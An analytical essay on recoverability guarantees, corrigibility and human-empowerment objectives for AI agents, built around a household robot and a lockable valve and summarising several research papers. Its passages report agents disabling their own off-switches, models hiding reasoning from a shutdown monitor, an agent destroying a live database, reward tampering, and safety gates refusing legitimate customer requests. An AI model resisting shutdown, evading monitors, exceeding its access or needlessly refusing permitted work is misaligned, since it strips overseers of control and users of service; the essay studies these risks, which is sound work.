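Rewards and penalties only make an agent more or less likely to keep the world recoverable, whereas a verifier in the guaranteed-safe AI programme has to establish that recovery is possible from every state the system could bring about. For a robot in a house with people, that depends on what the people do. If the guarantee has to hold whatever they do, the robot needs enough power to overcome anything they might try.

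### A valve that somebody else can lock

Suppose the household robot closes the valve on the water pipe to replace a washer. It can undo this by opening the valve, unless the resident has padlocked it shut. The robot and the resident take turns. On its turn, the robot can open or close an unlocked valve, or do nothing. The resident can do the same, and can also lock a closed valve or unlock a locked one.

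If the resident cooperates, the robot can undo its action. If the resident locks the valve and leaves it locked, it can't. A guarantee that the robot can always get the valve open again, whatever the resident does, therefore fails as soon as the robot closes the valve, because the resident moves next. The robot's equipment can change this:

| What the robot has | Can it always reopen the valve? |
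|---|---|
| No key | No, because the resident can leave the valve locked |
| A key, but unlocking and opening take separate turns | No, because the resident can lock the valve again in between |
| A key, and it can unlock and open in one turn | Yes |
| A key, and it keeps the padlock after unlocking | Yes |

Once the valve is locked, the robot needs a key, but a key isn't always enough. The robot also has to be faster than the resident or take the padlock away.

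The robot could satisfy the guarantee without a key if it never closed the valve itself and reopened it immediately whenever the resident closed it. The resident would then never get the extra turn needed to lock the valve, but also could not turn off their water. If the robot were the only one able to close the valve, it could satisfy the guarantee without overriding the resident, by leaving the valve open and not replacing the washer.

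So far, the guarantee covers only getting the valve open for a moment. A guarantee that the valve stays open is even stronger, because the robot would have to be able to stop the resident from closing it again.

### Who can force what

For the valve, the starting-state rule AG EF *init* becomes AG EF *open*. It holds even for a robot with no key, because the path to an open valve can depend on other people's helpful choices, and there is always some path on which the resident unlocks the valve.

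Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a notation that separates the robot's choices from other people's. They write ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ for what a team *A* can bring about, and define it by a game between two players. The protagonist makes all the team's choices, and the antagonist makes all the others. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F *open* is true in a state if the protagonist has a *winning strategy* there, meaning a rule for choosing moves that gets the valve open however the antagonist plays. If the team contains everybody, ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ means "on some path", and if it is empty, it means "on every path".

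There are then two recoverability properties for the valve:

- AG EF *open*: from every state, the robot and the resident could together get the valve open;
- AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F *open*: from every state, the robot could get the valve open whatever the resident did.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Gigamax, a computer with many processors that share memory. In the older notation, engineers had required that each processor always be able to read and write a memory cell eventually. That guarantees only that all the processors *could* cooperate to give each one access, which the paper calls "collaborative possibility". The version with ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ guarantees access whatever the other processors do, which the paper calls "adversarial possibility".

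Engineers want the adversarial version of the guarantee for processors, because nobody objects if one processor can override another. For a robot, the other agents include the resident. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) explains ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ as asserting that the team has "the power to enforce" a property, so requiring ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F *open* in every state means requiring that the robot always have the power to make *open* eventually true, even if the resident tries to prevent it.

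The requirement also limits what the resident can do. In a turn-based game like this, where both players can see the whole state, exactly one of them has a winning strategy. Either the robot can force the valve open or the resident can keep it shut indefinitely. So a guarantee that the robot can always recover is equivalent to a guarantee that the resident can never prevent recovery. This follows from the definitions, but it extends the original work, since Alur and colleagues were writing about hardware and software components.

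Computer scientists call this a *reachability game*, and a verifier can solve it by working backwards from the states in which the valve is open:

1. Add every state in which it is the robot's turn and at least one of its moves leads into the set.
2. Add every state in which it is the resident's turn and all of their moves lead into the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

For a robot with no key, step 1 adds the state in which the valve is closed but unlocked and it is the robot's turn. Step 2 doesn't add the same state on the resident's turn, because the resident could lock the valve, which leads out of the set. The procedure then stops, leaving out the state that the robot reaches by closing the valve. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the model usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. If the players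 see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable in general.

The two kinds of guarantee also differ when a designer adds people to the model. If a robot on its own satisfies ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F *open*, a larger system that contains the robot does too, but this isn't always true of the weaker property, EF *open*. A designer who verifies EF *open* in an empty house therefore can't assume that it will hold once people live there.

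### Worst cases in models of people

Control engineers use the same kind of game to verify physical systems. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), treats the controller as one player and outside disturbances as the other. In its aircraft example, the states to avoid are those in which two planes are within five miles of each other. The analysis finds every state from which the second plane could get that close despite the first plane's best efforts. When the target is a desirable state, such as a safe landing, the engineer instead checks whether some control reaches it despite the worst disturbance.

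*Back to Base* (2025) applies this to resets, which return a learning system to a starting region so it can try again without human help. It computes the states from which the controller "can win the game" of getting back while avoiding failure. This strong form of recoverability is sensible when the other player is the wind, because a drone that overcomes a gust wrongs nobody.

The game considers the worst the other player could do, whether or not that player is hostile. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) describes everyone outside the team as competing with it, but only as a way to picture the calculation. Bansal and colleagues explain that one of the possible disturbances will simply happen to be the worst. The resident may lock the valve for a good reason, for example because a plumber is working further along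 the pipe, but the guarantee still requires that the robot be able to open it.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using *nondeterminism* instead, which means listing each person's possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then check that the specification holds for every listed behaviour.

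For many specifications, such as "never hit a pedestrian", it is prudent to check the robot against every behavior in a set of possible human behaviors. For recoverability, this also means that the more cautious the model of people is, the more power the robot needs to pass. If the set includes a resident who locks the valve and never unlocks it, a robot with no key fails the check. The designer can give the robot a key, forbid it to close the valve, or remove that resident from the set, but then the guarantee doesn't cover a house in which somebody locks the valve. Dalrymple and colleagues propose nondeterminism to keep the model readable. They don't claim this link with power, which is an inference from their proposal.

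The order of the checks can also matter. Suppose the pipe has two taps, and on each turn the resident holds one shut while the robot simultaneously tries one. For any particular resident, some choice of taps would succeed. But no fixed rule succeeds against every resident, because some resident might hold whichever tap the robot tries each time. A verifier that looked for a separate recovery plan for each resident would approve this robot, although the robot doesn't know which resident it is facing. Letting the robot learn the resident's moves in advance would solve this problem, but that knowledge is also a form of power.

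### Assuming that people will eventually help

*Fairness* is a middle course between assuming that people will help and assuming that they may never help. Planners use the term for the assumption that an action repeated forever eventually produces every one of its possible outcomes. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses two notions from automated planning. An action is *weakly* reversible if, after each of its possible outcomes, the agent has some chance of getting back. It is *strongly* reversible if, assuming fairness, a policy guarantees return.

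If the resident's answers to a request were fair in this sense, a robot with no key could guarantee recovery by asking repeatedly. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for an unreliable network connection but a poor one for someone who has decided to keep the water off. It also sets no limit on how long the robot will have to wait.

To deal with the missing limit, Canonaco and colleagues add costs. Their example is a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the item becomes unavailable, but either way the agent can get back to where it was at a cost of 1. Once the agent has placed an order, getting the item back in the cart costs at least 3 if the item hasn't shipped and at least 12 if it has. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because each attempt to put the item back in the cart may fail. To guarantee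 an upper limit, the agent would have to stop other shoppers from buying the last one.

Canonaco and colleagues instead conclude that an action without an acceptable strong limit may call for human approval. An agent that follows this rule asks for approval when it lacks a guarantee, so it doesn't need to obtain a key. The resident can also object before the valve is closed, when objecting is easy.

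### Choosing who does the recovering

Nothing in the notation requires the robot to be on the team. The designer can choose any team and treat everybody else, including the robot, as a possible opponent:

| Who must be able to recover | Property | When it holds for the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody together | AG EF *open* | Somebody has the key |
| The robot, whatever the resident does | AG ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F *open* | The robot can defeat the padlock, or prevents the resident from using it |
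| The resident, whatever the robot does | AG ⟨⟨resident⟩⟩F *open* | The resident has the key, and the robot can't lock the valve or take the key |
| A separate system, whatever the robot does | AG ⟨⟨bypass⟩⟩F *water* | An automatic bypass pipe exists, and nobody can close it |

When the resident is the one who recovers, the strong reading protects them against the robot. It limits the robot's power, because a robot that acquired its own padlock could violate the property.

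An influential list of requirements for AI systems contains the same idea. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a *corrigible* agent, one that accepts correction, should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. In the off-switch world, preserving this ability would mean the resident could bring about OFF from every state.

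If the agent must *ensure* that the programmers keep their ability to switch it off, whatever anybody else does, it needs power over burglars, careless electricians and rival programmers, and so it holds the winning strategy again. The designer can avoid this with a rule that no action the agent takes may turn a state in which the programmers can switch it off into one in which they can't. This guarantee is weaker, because the programmers could still lose that ability through somebody else's actions, but the agent needs no extra power to satisfy it. Repairing a broken button is an intermediate case, because an agent that can rewire the button to work can also rewire it to fail.

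A person's ability to stop a system also gives little protection if the system can influence whether they want to. *Human Control* (2023) uses the example of a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The user can close the window at any moment, so a check of ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F *closed* succeeds, yet the chatbot may be very good at keeping them from closing it. The paper therefore defines *shutdown instructability*, which requires the agent to follow the person's instructions fully and not to influence the person inappropriately. It proves that an agent with this property benefits the person and preserves their control. Ordinary verification of who can force what misses inappropriate influence because it counts any strategy the person could in principle follow, including ones the chatbot has talked them out of.

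Engineers have long used separate systems for recovery. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car has a main system with a full set of rules and one or more backup systems with a smaller core specification. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the assumptions behind the main system's guarantee still hold, and hand control to a backup if they don't. The backup needs the power to take control of the car, but it is much simpler than the main system, so engineers can verify it more easily, and it has no other task to use that power for. Since the backup's guarantee must hold whatever the main system does, the main system must have no way to disable the backup.

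### Recovery in software agents

These choices now matter in practice because software agents edit files, run commands and send messages. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for classing an action as exactly restorable, or R1. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If recovery needs a human, the action belongs in R3, "hard to recover". An action's class therefore depends on the agent's access as well as on the action itself.

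The deployment, meaning the organisation's own installation of the agent, has to supply the backups, the recovery commands and the checks that protect other people's later work, because the classifier doesn't carry out any recovery. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools, of which 203 change something. Its draft labels put 115 of these in the irreversible class, R4, and 31 in R1. These labels are uncertain. When one author, assisted by AI suggestions, rated 148 of the tools, 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were higher.

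They also tested what undoing an agent's edit does to a file that a colleague may have changed in the meantime:

| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undone | Undone | Undone |
| Edited another paragraph | Undone, but the colleague's work is lost | Not undone, colleague's work kept | Undone, colleague's work kept |
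| Edited the same line | Undone, but the colleague's work is lost | Not undone, colleague's work kept | Not undone, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the saved copy is the only one of the three methods that works whatever the colleague did, but it erases the colleague's work. The other two protect that work by sometimes leaving the agent's changes in place. A guarantee that the agent can always restore the file would rule out both.

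Similar things happened with other tools. In the version-control system Git, a simple command meant to undo the agent's commit removed a contributor's later commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. These were small local tests in which the edits happened one after another, so they don't cover simultaneous edits.

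Kang, Cho and colleagues (*POLAR*, 2026) built a gate that refuses a tool call unless it can find a sequence of other calls that would reverse it. A person writes down in advance which tools undo which. The gate scores a sequence by its weakest step and refuses any call that scores below 0.8. It checks the sequence against the current state without simulating the state that would follow, so it establishes at most that recovery is possible if nobody interferes. Kang and colleagues stress that finding a sequence does not prove that recovery will succeed.

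In tests with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, the gate raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. In retail, five of the six got worse, one by 0.24. One likely reason is that customers often ask for actions that are hard to reverse, and an agent that refuses them fails its task.

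In *CoAgent* (2026), a framework that coordinates several agents can undo their tool calls. Each tool has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a full copy of a database before a command deletes it. The second does the work, and the third reverses it. The framework can run the third part at any time until the agent's session commits its changes. Some tools, such as those that make a payment or send external mail, have no reverse part, so the framework holds back their calls until every agent earlier in its ordering has committed.

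*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the decision to the user instead. When the user asks for a rollback, the system plans it from its record of completed actions. It shows the user which steps it can restore and marks those it can't compensate for automatically, such as a sent message.

Arrangements like these are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Most of the difficulty arises before rollback, because a system can't reverse the effects of a bad record if nobody logged which decisions the record influenced.

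### What access an agent needs to undo its own work

To undo an edit to a shared file, an agent must be able to read the old version, store a copy somewhere safe, and write to the file again. It should also be able to tell whether anyone has changed the file since its edit. If it can already edit the file, it needs little extra access beyond the storage and permission to keep writing to the file for as long as someone might want to undo the edit.

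The agent needs much more if the undo has to work whatever others do. A colleague might delete the stored copy, so the agent would need exclusive control of the storage. An administrator might revoke the agent's permission, so the agent would need to be able to stop the administrator. Revoking access serves the same purpose here as the padlock on the valve, and people often stop a misbehaving software agent this way. Waghmare and Sufi list permission changes and access revocation among the conditions that their experiments don't cover.

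Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has two safeguards against an agent that widens its access to make its actions count as restorable. It judges an action by the authority the agent already has, and it places changes to access and credentials in R3 or higher, so the default gate requires a person's approval first. The pressure to widen access may instead come from people. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody was attacking the agent, their main gate would have requested approval 1,904 times. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. An operator tired of approving requests could reduce them by giving the agent broader write access and automatic backups, which would move some actions into R1.

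Broader write access also makes accidents more serious. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake"), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, and the article treats the episode as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted rights. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. These are single incidents, but they illustrate why backups should be kept where the agent can't overwrite them. An agent with full control of both the data and the backups could always restore the data after someone else's mistake, but one mistake of its own could destroy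 both.

A better approach is to give the agent a narrow way to undo a particular action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that when a user changes their mind halfway through a task, some of the cost of adapting is unavoidable, however well the agent plans. A booked ticket has a cancellation fee, and a settled payment may be final. They prove this directly from their definitions of the classes of action. The practical conclusion is that reducing these costs requires changing the tools, by adding cancellation functions or postponing irreversible steps.

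A function that cancels one order within an hour lets an agent undo that order without access to the whole ordering system. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, the user also triggered the undoing by changing the instructions. The agent then rolled back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced results as good as starting again and wasted about one fifteenth as many steps.

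Whether an agent that needs an undo path will try to acquire one is a separate empirical question. Kang and colleagues measured task scores, and Waghmare and Sufi replayed old runs without letting the agents respond to the gate. Neither study would have detected an agent that sought wider permissions to pass the gate.

### Pairing caution with limits on power

Caution about irreversible actions doesn't by itself limit an agent's power, because the agent can acquire the means to reverse more of its actions. Shu and Wei would deny AI systems the authority to make irreversible decisions and also bar them from directly controlling critical resources, such as computing clusters, energy controls, privileged credentials and capital accounts. They would also limit how fast a system can increase its own permissions or capacity without outside approval.

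Shu and Wei present a theorem that people stay in control if these three conditions hold. The theorem adds little to the conditions, because its proof assumes that capping an AI system's authority in these ways leaves it with less authority than the most powerful human institution. Combining a ban on acquiring resources with a ban on irreversible actions is still a sound design, because each covers cases the other misses. The first would not stop an agent from deleting a database it already had access to, and the second would not stop it from collecting keys.

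In the valve example, the paired rules would forbid the robot from taking the key or the padlock, and from reopening the valve whenever the resident closed it. They would also forbid it from closing the valve without asking the resident first, since the resident might lock it. If the resident was out and the pipe had burst, the robot would have to wait, unless somebody had approved that case in advance.

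## Preserving people's options instead of the agent's

Most of the rewards and penalties described so far count what the robot can still do, so they can miss harm to the people around it. A flying robot that knocks away the ladder to the roof can still get up there, but the resident can no longer do any of the things they used to do there.

Turner is less worried about this as long as people can still correct the robot. On this view, the robot's options are a proxy for theirs, because if the robot does whatever the resident asks, the resident can bring about anything the robot can.

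An agent can preserve its own ability to pursue goals without preserving anyone else's. A robot that protects its ability to earn money, in case it needs money for some later goal, has no reason to let the residents earn any. The robot's options help the residents only if it stays correctable, and a robot that must keep its own options open has a reason to disable its off-switch. So a designer has to either ensure separately that the robot stays correctable or measure people's options directly.

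### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction. The agent first gets a free way to refuse changes to its goal, including shutdown. Its reward for each action is the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by refusing, and disabling the off-switch would only waste time.

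Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same performance as the old one up to the first correction, provided that the old goal places no value on its own survival. If disabling the switch doesn't reduce the agent's reward, the agent has no incentive to leave it alone, so Hudson advises designers to make interference reduce the reward at least slightly. The method worked in gridworlds. In a test with language models, a version that changed only the prompt greatly reduced how often the models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

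### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds deference into the goal itself. The setting is a one-round game in which neither the agent nor the person sees the whole state of the world. The agent sends a message and makes one of three moves: it disables the off-switch and acts, turns itself off, or proposes an action and waits for the person to answer "on" or "off". Its reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

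| Rank | Term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move |
| 2 | Switch access | minus the change in the expected chance that the off-switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores, as in attainable utility preservation |
| 5 | Task | between −*B* and *B* |

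The second term is

$$U_2=-\Big|\,\mathbb E_{S\sim b}[u(S)]-\mathbb E_{S\sim b'}[u(S)]\,\Big|$$

Here $u(S)$ is 1 if the answer "off" would shut the agent down in state $S$ and 0 if it wouldn't. The agent's beliefs about the state are $b$ before the round and $b'$ after it. An agent that lowers the chance of a working switch from 0.9 to 0.2 scores −0.7. Because the formula takes the absolute difference, it penalises repairing a broken switch as much as breaking a working one.

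The definition of $u$ also needs a correction. Nayebi counts a switch as working if waiting and hearing "off" leads to a shutdown state, but defines the shutdown states to include every state that follows waiting and hearing "off". Taken literally, this definition makes $u$ always 1 and the term always 0. A designer would have to define the shutdown states independently, for example as those in which the agent can no longer act.

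Call the weights α₁ to α₅, in descending order, and let $c$ be the smallest nonzero low-impact penalty. Theorem 1 requires that

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅

By the theorem, when $B$ = 1 and $c$ = 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough to make every optimal agent wait, leave the switch as it was, tell the truth, incur no low-impact penalty, and otherwise do its task as well as it can.

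The proof takes any policy that sometimes acts or turns itself off and replaces those moves with waiting. Even in the worst case, where the agent loses on truthfulness, impact and the task all at once, its total score rises by at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2*B*α₅ for each replaced move. With the weights above, this is 68 − 67 = 1. Similar replacements handle lies and high-impact messages. Switch access needs no argument, because waiting never disables the switch in this game.

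The theorem proves that an agent will wait if it values waiting more than everything else combined. It is useful mainly because it gives how large the gaps between the weights must be. The result also doesn't depend on how much the person knows or how sensibly they answer, both of which affected the agent's willingness to wait in earlier versions of the off-switch game.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, but the person always answers "on", so a perfectly correctable agent does harm. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the person answers "off" whenever shutdown is better and that shutdown does no harm on average.

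Ranking low impact above the task also gives the agent a reason to talk people out of some tasks, a side effect that Nayebi doesn't discuss. If a person wants something done that will change the auxiliary scores, the agent avoids the penalty only if the person answers "off". The agent isn't allowed to lie, but it can steer the person toward that answer by choosing which truths to mention.

### More rounds, and agents that others have modified

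The guarantee weakens quickly over several rounds. It requires each term's margin in one round to exceed everything the agent could gain or lose in all later rounds. Nayebi calculates that weights alone can meet this requirement only if γ is below 1/3, even in the best case, and suggests capping rewards for more patient agents. But the weights of the three terms ranked above low impact must be larger than low impact's own weight, and they also count towards the later rounds, which brings the limit below 1/9. With γ that low, rewards two steps ahead barely affect the agent's choices. If the agent's learning or planning is imperfect, the bound on the probability of a violation also grows at least ninefold with every extra round.

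Nayebi motivates the ranking with a proof that no single reward function can keep an agent correctable in every environment. In the proof, the agent can permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant. But a weighted sum of five terms is itself a single reward function, so the ranked agent would also tamper with its rewards if it could. The theorem's one-round game doesn't include that option.

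In an open environment, someone might also modify the agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the correctability conditions. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs it and violates the conditions if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict violations could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

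The result rules out a test that works for every agent, but many particular agents can still be checked. A verifier working on a finite model, as in the valve example, avoids the problem because it has only finitely many states to check. Nayebi also proves that a verifier can efficiently check a fixed number of steps for any agent without seeing private data such as the model's weights.

### A reward for human power

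Nayebi's design protects one option in particular, the ability to say "off". Heitzig and Potham instead want the robot to increase people's power in general, without learning what anyone actually wants. They start from their goal-based measure of one person's power, $I_h$ (log₂ *k* bits for a choice of *k* certain goals). Their 2026 paper combines it across people, and then across time and chance:

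$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

With ξ = 1, the quantity $2^{-\xi I_h}$ works as a measure of powerlessness. It is 1 for someone with no choice at all, 1/2 for someone with two options, and 1/4 for someone with four. The robot tries to keep the total small, both now and later. It is a *soft* maximiser, so it usually picks better actions but not always the best one:

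$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto 2^{\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=-\log_2\mathbb E\big[2^{-L(s')}\big]$$

A higher β makes the robot choose the best action more reliably. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it could do great damage to those aspects.

Axioms, together with some technical conditions, determine the formula for $P$ except for the value of ξ. The score must depend only on how much power each person has, not on who has it. It must rise when anyone gains power and stay the same when an all-powerful person is added. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, must raise it. Delaying everyone's goals equally must not change which of two situations ranks higher. The axioms for time and for chance each allow three kinds of formula, and Heitzig and Potham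 choose the one that penalises uneven power over time and uncertain outcomes.

The formula is meant to protect a person's last choice. If *k* other people have two options each and *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain in their power can justify reducing that person's options from two to one. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains for only one other. If there are two others, the robot can justify the loss by giving each of them more than four options. To protect one person against gains for eight billion others, ξ would have to be at least 33.

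Measuring people's options fixes the sushi problem. While the dish is within reach, the diner can choose whether to eat it, which is worth 1 bit. Taking the dish away would remove that choice and leave the diner with 0 bits, so the robot has no reason to take it. But the diner also has 0 bits after eating, so the robot gains if dinner takes longer.

Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the formula in their 2025 paper. In a small gridworld, a locked door separated a person from the other cells, which all counted as possible goals. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without information about the person's goal. But the person gained options and lost none, so the test didn't cover the difficult cases.

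### The robot's own switch and its own power

The 2026 paper predicts several desirable behaviours. The robot avoids offering more options than a person can handle, follows useful social norms and asks for confirmation. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and discounts each extra step by 1 per cent. Their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two.

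The predictions for shutdown are more worrying. Heitzig and Potham give the robot a pause button and a destroy button, which it can enable or disable. Enabling a button gives the person an extra choice, worth 1 bit. Pressing the pause button takes away the robot's help temporarily, and pressing the destroy button takes it away permanently. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled.

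In their simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, and γ = 0.99. The robot also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use it more than about one time in 11. By their approximation, it leaves the destroy button enabled only if it expects the person to use it less than about once in 1,000 steps. A more useful robot has a stronger reason to disable its own switches.

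The same thing happens in the off-switch world. Suppose the robot is in FREE and the resident's possible goals are for it to be in OFF, FREE, A or B. If the robot goes to OFF when asked, the resident has 0 bits from then on. If it refuses but still goes to the other three places on request, the resident keeps log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits. With β = 5, the value in the 2025 experiment, and the other exponents set so that only the number of options matters, the robot is about 243 times as likely to stay on as to obey. The robot still has a reason to resist shutdown, but that reason is now to preserve the resident's options instead of its own.

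Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to protect its own existence and functionality. They also describe *inadvertent power-seeking*, in which a robot does research for people and shares the results, but gains more power than they do because only the robot can understand some of the results. They find it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power rises too.

I would be more concerned about it, because the formula gives the robot's own power no weight. It also uses the robot's expected behavior to calculate what people can attain, so a robot that owned every key in the house and opened every door on request would score as well as one that left the keys with the residents. This repeats the original stand-in argument, which still depends on the robot continuing to do as people ask.

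They propose having the robot assume that it may break down or become corrupted. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that it stops working for good, residents who rely on it to open doors have only a 37 per cent chance of still being able to do so after 100 days. Residents with their own keys don't have this problem, so the robot has a reason to hand the keys over.

### Helping one person at another's expense

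In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) asked how an assistant that serves one user affects a *bystander*, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant is not trying to help. They measured the bystander's empowerment as the information that the bystander's actions carry about where the bystander will be three steps later. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's empowerment, summed over an episode, is lower than it would have been with an assistant that moved at random.

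They tested this in randomly generated 5 × 5 gridworlds containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Whenever the user or the bystander reached their goal square, a new goal appeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Nothing in its reward concerned the bystander. There were four sets of 100 layouts, which differed in what the assistant could do:

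| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant expected other people to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. An assistant with more abilities was not always worse for the bystander.

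The researchers also looked at the layouts with the most disempowerment. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move it. Leaving the box there counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving at random would sometimes have shifted it. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one caused no loss.

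These percentages don't measure how common the problem is outside the experiment, because the program that generated the layouts put boxes around the user and kept other boxes off the bystander's shortest route. This gave the assistant a reason to move boxes in a cramped space where the bystander had something to lose. The results do show that an assistant with no interest in the bystander can disempower them just by doing its job.

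As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried this in 110 further layouts, in 106 of which the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached their goals significantly less often. The researchers gave both people equal weight but note that no weighting is obviously correct. An assistant with many bystanders would also need to know what each of them could do.

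### Someone who wants to give up options

The case for empowering people applies instrumental convergence to them. If power helps with nearly any final goal, as *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues, an AI that increases someone's power should help them whatever their goals are. But people hold options to use them, and using one often means giving up others. *questions about value lock in paternalism and empowerment*, a comment from a supporter of the approach, concedes that people periodically want to "spend" some of their options. The commenter is fairly optimistic because most such spending converts one kind of option into another, such as buying a house with savings.

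Some choices don't fit that description. Suppose the resident asks the robot to burn their old diaries. Once it does, they can no longer choose whether to keep them. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to obey eventually, because if it always refused, the resident would never have had the choice. In their formal example, though, the robot commits in advance to obeying after a fixed number of confirmations. Without that commitment, it could always keep the choice open a little longer by asking for confirmation again.

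Their prediction for self-harm shows the paternalism more clearly. The robot gives someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes that they will most probably not do so, just as it left its destroy button enabled only if it believed people were unlikely to press it. Many would accept this for a person in a crisis, but the formula applies equally to someone who has thought carefully about refusing medical treatment. It measures lost options regardless of whether the person chose to lose them.

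Heitzig and Potham also suggest using human power as a constraint on a robot that otherwise helps its user. The robot could take an action only if the action didn't lower people's long-term power below its present level. This would be even stricter about the diaries, since no reason the resident gave could outweigh the constraint. A designer could exempt losses of power that a person has knowingly approved for themselves, but the robot would then have to recognise informed consent, which is much harder to specify than a set of reachable goals.

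### Two people whose options conflict

*Agentic AI* (2026) gives the right to be forgotten as an example of a conflict between people's interests. Someone who has a search result removed gains control over their reputation, while people who publish or search for information lose something. The paper leaves open how to settle such conflicts.

Heitzig and Potham's formula does settle them. Suppose one resident has 1 bit of power and another has 3. With ξ = 1, their combined powerlessness is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. If the robot can move one bit from the second resident to the first, it will, because both then have 2 bits and the total falls to 0.5. Yang and colleagues' joint objective gives both outcomes the same score, because it adds up the bits and the sum is 4 either way.

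This rule is reasonable for sharing a socket but strange for a burglary, because the score may not depend on who the people are or what they have done. If the burglar has fewer options than the resident, the formula by itself favours letting the burglar take something. Heitzig and Potham would answer that the robot follows social norms that help most people attain their goals, including respect for property. The resident's protection then depends on how well the robot models people's behaviour.

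Preserving people's options also requires deciding whose options count. The comment about "spending" options names this as its second major problem, and argues that the agents to empower should not just be individual human brains. Heitzig and Potham expect a similar problem in deciding who counts as human when their method is applied on a very large scale.

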